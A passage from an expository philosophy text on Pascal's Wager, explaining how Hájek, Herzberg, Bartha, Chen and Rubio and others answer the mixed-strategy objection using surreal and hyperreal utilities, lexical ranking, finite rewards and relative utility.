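(0.3 × ∞) + (0.7 × 9.9) = ∞

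A lost toss gives the agent new information and a reason to recalculate. Under this plan, the agent may get no such information for fifty years, so they never return to the original decision with worse prospects. The delay can be even longer, as long as the agent has some chance of living to the end of it. The plan has to be sincere, because someone who is certain that they will postpone belief every time has no chance of believing, and their expected utility is finite. Under Schlesinger's rule, the agent should not wait, because waiting reduces the chance of salvation from 0.01 to 0.003.

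Monton also limits his conclusion to people who can choose what they believe. That excludes Pascal's opponent, who protests that he cannot believe.

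## Replies that replace the infinite utility

The coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering for God because half of ∞ is still ∞. A defender of the wager can therefore try to give salvation a value that shrinks when halved. Hájek did this, constructing four new versions of the wager after arguing that Pascal's was invalid. He considers all four valid but doubts that Pascal could have accepted any of them, because a reward that shrinks when halved can also be improved.

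Hájek sets two requirements for a repair. First, salvation must outweigh everything else in the table, so that the exact value of p doesn't matter. He thinks the argument would no longer be Pascal's without this. Second, an act with a lower q must have a lower expected utility. The value ∞ meets only the first requirement. The finite prize of 10,000 from the earlier example meets the second but fails the first, because an agent who gives God one chance in a million should decline the wager.

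### An infinite number that can be halved

Hájek's first repair uses the surreal numbers, which John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Conway builds each number from two sets of existing numbers, a left set and a right set, and the new number lies between them. Two empty sets give 0, and 0 on the left with nothing on the right gives 1. All the whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) on the left with nothing on the right give ω, an infinite number. The whole numbers on the left with ω on the right give ω − 1, which is smaller than ω but still infinite. The system also contains ω/2, √ω and the infinitesimal 1/ω, and the ordinary rules of arithmetic hold throughout.

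Suppose that salvation is worth ω to the agent in the running example, for whom p = 0.01, f1 = 0, f2 = −10 and f3 = 10. The expected utilities are:

- Wager for God outright: (ω × 0.01) + (−10 × 0.99) = 0.01ω − 9.9
- Toss a coin: 1/2 × (0.01ω − 9.9) + 1/2 × 9.9 = 0.005ω
- Wager against God outright: 9.9

With ω, wagering outright beats the coin toss by 0.005ω − 9.9, an infinite amount. Going for a beer, with one chance in a thousand of later wagering for God, is worth about 0.00001ω. That is still infinite, so everyone who might convert has infinite expected utility whatever they do. Hájek finds this curious but thinks a defender could accept it, because the acts are ranked correctly.

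Surreal utilities also make finite goods count again. If the agent is equally likely to wager for God whether or not they take the $10 coin bet, the ω terms are equal and taking the bet is better by 4.5. But if taking it lowers their chance of ever wagering for God by one in a billion, they lose 0.00000000001ω in expected utility and should decline. Schlesinger's rule has the same uncomfortable consequence.

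The repair can fail if p is infinitesimal. For an agent whose p is 1/ω, the infinite prize and the infinitesimal probability cancel:

- Wager for God outright: (ω × 1/ω) + (−10 × (1 − 1/ω)) ≈ −9
- Wager against God outright: (0 × 1/ω) + (10 × (1 − 1/ω)) ≈ 10

This agent should wager against God. With a larger infinitesimal, such as p = 1/√ω, the prize would contribute √ω, which is still infinite. Hájek suggests that someone might arrive at infinitesimal probabilities by imagining infinitely many possible gods, each with different conditions for salvation, and seeing no reason to favour one over another. He reads Pascal as excluding infinitesimals, but showing that rationality forbids every infinitesimal value of p is harder than showing that it forbids zero.

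### Comparing heavenly value first

Another of Hájek's repairs gives each outcome two values, one earthly and one heavenly. The heavenly value is 1 for salvation and 0 for every other outcome. The agent calculates an expectation for each kind of value, then ranks acts by their heavenly expectation, using earthly expectation only to break ties.

In the running example, the heavenly expectation is 0.01 for wagering for God outright and 0.005 for the coin toss. Wagering for God therefore ranks higher, whatever one loses on earth by doing so. It also beats wagering against God when p is infinitesimal, because even an infinitesimal heavenly expectation exceeds zero. Hájek says this is as close as he can come to vindicating Pascal's remark that one should bet even with a single favourable chance among an infinity.

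In a third version, salvation is a finite pleasure that lasts forever, and the agent compares outcomes by their average utility over time. That average is 1 for salvation and 0 for a life that ends, so wagering outright is again worth 0.01 and the coin toss 0.005.

### A very large finite reward

Hájek's last repair gives salvation a finite utility, f. If f is 1,000,000, wagering for God outright is worth 9,990.1 in the running example and the coin toss is worth 5,000. The table compares this version with the surreal and two-part versions, with the earthly value of a religious life set at −10 whether or not God exists.

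| Strategy | Surreal utility | Earthly and heavenly expectation | Finite utility, f = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 0.01ω − 9.9 | −10 and 0.01 | 9,990.1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.005ω | −0.05 and 0.005 | 5,000 |
| Roll a die | about 0.0017ω + 6.6 | 6.58 and about 0.0017 | about 1,673.3 |
| Wager against God outright | 9.9 | 9.9 and 0 | 9.9 |

If f is a million, an agent who assigns God's existence a probability of one in a million should not wager for God. Wagering for God is worth about −9 to that agent, and wagering against God is worth about 10. With the other payoffs unchanged, f would have to exceed 19,999,980 before the agent should wager for God.

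Hájek proposes choosing f after finding out who needs persuading. Only finitely many people will ever live, so among those who give God a positive real probability, someone gives the lowest. If f is large enough for that person, it is large enough for everyone else in that group. Hájek and Jackson add that ordinary decision theory can handle this version without changes.

However, f is supposed to be the agent's own utility for salvation. A theorist can calculate how much the most sceptical person would have to value salvation for the argument to work, but this doesn't show that they value it that much. With an infinite utility, Pascal could at least point to the reward's infinity to explain why p made no difference.

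### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek's main objection to all four repairs is that they no longer make salvation the best thing possible. Pascal wrote that adding a unit to infinity changes nothing, a property called reflexivity under addition. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, and f + 1 is greater than f. Since ω² is infinitely many times greater than ω, salvation would be as negligible next to a reward worth ω² as earthly pleasures are next to salvation. The two-part version does somewhat better, since nothing can raise the heavenly value above 1. But Hájek asks why there should be only two kinds of value. If a third took priority over both, an outcome with it would be far better than salvation.

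This gives Pascal's defenders a dilemma. If salvation is reflexive under both addition and multiplication, as ∞ is, the mixed strategies are as good as outright wagering. If it is reflexive under neither, the strategies are ranked correctly, but something could be better than salvation. Pascal needs a reward that stays the same when something is added to it but shrinks when multiplied by one half, and Hájek saw no prospect of finding one.

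Ordinary arithmetic shows why this is difficult. If S + 1 = S, subtracting S from both sides gives 1 = 0. If doubling S leaves it unchanged, halving both sides gives S = S/2, and the coin toss is again as good as wagering for God outright. So in any number system that allows these steps, including the surreal numbers, S lacks one of the properties that Pascal needs.

*Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (Herzberg 2011) avoids the problem by leaving out some of these operations. It adds to the real numbers an infinite value I for salvation and a smaller infinite value qI for every probability q between 0 and 1. Adding a real number to any of these infinite values changes nothing, so I + 1 = I. But 0.5I is less than I, and I + I is undefined. In the running example, wagering for God outright is worth 0.01I and tossing a coin is worth 0.005I. The combination that Hájek thought impossible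 is therefore mathematically consistent.

However, this reply still allows ties between acts that differ in finite value. If eating lunch (worth 5) and touching a hot stove (worth −50) leave an agent with the same small chance of salvation, the two acts tie, just as they did in Pascal's Revenge, because their finite values disappear when added to the same infinite value. Herzberg's theorem connecting these values with preferences applies only to someone who is indifferent among all outcomes except salvation. He defends this attitude on theological grounds, arguing that God might leave unbelievers alone and that the earthly benefits of faith might make up for its sacrifices. The agent in the running example does not share this attitude, since they regard a religious life without God as a real loss. Herzberg himself prefers to drop the requirement that I + 1 = I.

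### Does salvation have to be the best thing possible?

Jackson and Rogers reply that the dilemma is a problem for Pascal's theology more than for a revised wager. They are more confident that a 0.9 chance of salvation is better than a 0.1 chance than they are that nothing could be better than salvation, so they would give up the second claim if they had to choose. Their method resembles Hájek's long-run average. They compare the values of two heavens over longer and longer periods and take the limit of the ratio. This also handles the choice between ecstasy and moderate happiness that Schlesinger's rule got wrong. If ecstasy is worth 100 units a day and moderate happiness 1, a 0.49 chance of ecstasy has an expected value of 49 units a day, compared with 0.5 for a 0.5 chance of moderate happiness.

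Michael Rota and Sylvia Wenmackers try to keep salvation as the best possible outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rota suggests that salvation could be the best thing possible for humans as they actually are, even if we can conceive of something greater. Wenmackers points out that a larger number on the utility scale need not correspond to any actual reward. Similarly, no candidate can score 101 on an exam marked out of 100, even though the number exists.

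Hájek had considered a reply like Rota's, that people have a saturation point beyond which further rewards make no difference to them. He answered that this does not solve the problem, because God could have given people a higher saturation point. The objection is fair if Pascal must promise the greatest reward that any being could enjoy. It has less force if he needs to promise only that the person making the bet could not do better, which is enough for a decision table. Wenmackers's point also seems right, since the agent chooses among outcomes, and the unused numbers on the scale are not outcomes. Still, neither reply fits Pascal's statement that adding to infinity changes nothing.

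Some authors doubt that he should have wanted this property. Herzberg observes that a saved person would presumably be even happier if the people they loved were also saved. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, question whether it is rational to be indifferent between salvation alone and salvation plus an apple.

### Infinite damnation

By 2018, Hájek had collected twelve valid reformulations of the wager. One of them keeps salvation at ∞, so it still can't be bettered, and changes f1 instead. Wagering against a God who exists now leads to damnation, with a utility of −∞. In the running example, the expected utilities become:

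- Wager for God outright: (∞ × 0.01) + (−10 × 0.99) = ∞
- Wager against God outright: (−∞ × 0.01) + (10 × 0.99) = −∞
- Toss a coin: (1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × −∞), which is undefined

The coin toss no longer ties with wagering for God. Biasing the coin, even heavily towards heads, does not change this, because any mixture of ∞ and −∞ is undefined.

But it isn't clear that the agent should wager for God. Hájek and Jackson pointed out, about an agent who is still deliberating, that infinity is not greater than an undefined quantity, so wagering outright does not have a higher expected utility than tossing the coin. It has the highest expected utility only if the agent first excludes every act whose expected utility is undefined, and Pascal's premises give no reason to do this.

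A more serious problem arises if an attempt to wager for God can fail. Suppose an unbeliever thinks that a year in a monastery has a 0.4 chance of producing lasting belief. If failure means damnation should God exist, the year's expected utility is (0.4 × ∞) + (0.6 × −∞), which is undefined. It remains undefined even if the chance of success is 0.999. Wagering outright has infinite expected utility only for someone who is certain of keeping to it until death, and few unbelievers could be certain of that. For everyone else, the expected utility of a sincere attempt at religion is undefined, as is that of the coin toss. The expected utility of going to lunch is also undefined if the agent gives some chance to wagering for God later and some chance to never doing so. The agent therefore cannot compare these acts, whereas in the original objection they tied.

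A defender could reply that God saves anyone who sincerely tries. Jackson and Rogers note that some religions might require only this. But if the agent gives any positive real probability to a God who damns those who try and fail, the −∞ returns and the expected utility is undefined again.

Surreal numbers would make these acts comparable. If salvation is worth ω and damnation −ω, the infinite part of the monastery's value is 0.01 × (0.4 − 0.6)ω = −0.002ω. Carrying on as before, with a 0.001 chance of conversion, gives −0.00998ω. The monastery is therefore the better choice, but ω is not the greatest possible utility, so Hájek's dilemma applies again. Making damnation infinitely bad also conflicts with Pascal's remark about God's justice, which was Hájek's reason for keeping f1 finite.

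### Preferences and the continuity axiom

Edward McClennen objected that premise 3 has no justification when utilities are infinite. The theorems that usually justify it assume the continuity axiom, which an infinite utility violates because no gamble between salvation and nothing is worth exactly $1.

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, shows that infinite utility violates other axioms as well. Under one of them, an agent choosing between two gambles with the same prizes should prefer the one with the better chance of the better prize. Infinite utility violates this axiom because a 0.9 chance of salvation has the same expected utility as a 0.1 chance. The axiom is in effect Schlesinger's rule applied to prizes of every size. Sorensen called the rule ad hoc, but anyone who defends expected utility by appealing to these axioms has already accepted it.

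Herzberg keeps a weaker form of continuity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which, like the surreals, include infinite and infinitesimal numbers and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If salvation is worth an infinite hyperreal H, a 1/H chance of it is worth exactly 1, so the gamble can match $1. Herzberg proves that expected hyperreal utility can represent preferences that are complete, transitive, unaffected by mixing both options with the same third gamble, and continuous in this weaker sense, provided they are defined in a way that meets a technical condition. It follows that wagering for God outright is better than any mixture whose chance of ending in wagering against God is not infinitesimal, as long as p is not infinitesimal either. However, the agent must have preferences about infinitesimal chances, which is demanding for a real person.

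Chen and Rubio prove a similar theorem for surreal utilities, limited to decisions with finitely many possible states. Their ranking of mixtures follows from the arithmetic, since ω is greater than qω whenever q is less than 1. They acknowledge that the theory cannot represent someone who would refuse any payment to accept even an infinitesimal reduction in their chance of salvation. If salvation is worth ω, cutting the chance by 1/ω lowers expected utility by only 1, so the theory implies that this person should accept a payment worth 2. Hájek's two-part ranking can represent the refusal.

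Bartha gives up continuity and keeps the other axioms. He defines the utility of one outcome relative to another, measured from a third "base" outcome that is no better than either, instead of assigning salvation a utility of its own. When all the utilities are finite, the relative utility is a ratio, so if the base outcome is worth 0, an outcome worth 10 has a utility of 2 relative to one worth 5. Salvation is infinitely good relative to $1 if the agent would choose any gamble that gives a positive real chance of salvation, and the base outcome otherwise, over a certain $1. Bartha therefore defines infinite value through choices between gambles, without using an infinite number.

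Bartha proves that the relative utility of a gamble is its expected relative utility, and advises agents to maximise utility relative to the best outcome. When salvation is the best outcome, it has a relative utility of 1 and every earthly outcome has 0. Wagering for God outright is then worth 0.01 in the running example, and tossing a coin is worth 0.005. Lunch and the hot stove still have the same relative utility if they carry the same chance of salvation, so Bartha treats maximal relative utility as necessary but not sufficient for an act to be best.

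Bartha thinks his approach also escapes Hájek's dilemma. On this approach, salvation has no fixed value to which anyone could add 1, and its utility relative to any earthly good is ∞, which cannot increase. He admits that someone might still imagine a reward infinitely better than salvation, but replies that his theory does not require one to exist.

Bartha points out that his definition changes what the wager can achieve. Calling salvation infinitely valuable relative to earthly goods already means that the agent would give up any of those goods for any positive real chance of salvation. Pascal's argument was supposed to lead people to that preference, but Bartha's version assumes it. Someone who has the preference can now explain why they should not toss a coin, but the argument gives someone who would rather keep their earthly goods no reason to change their mind.
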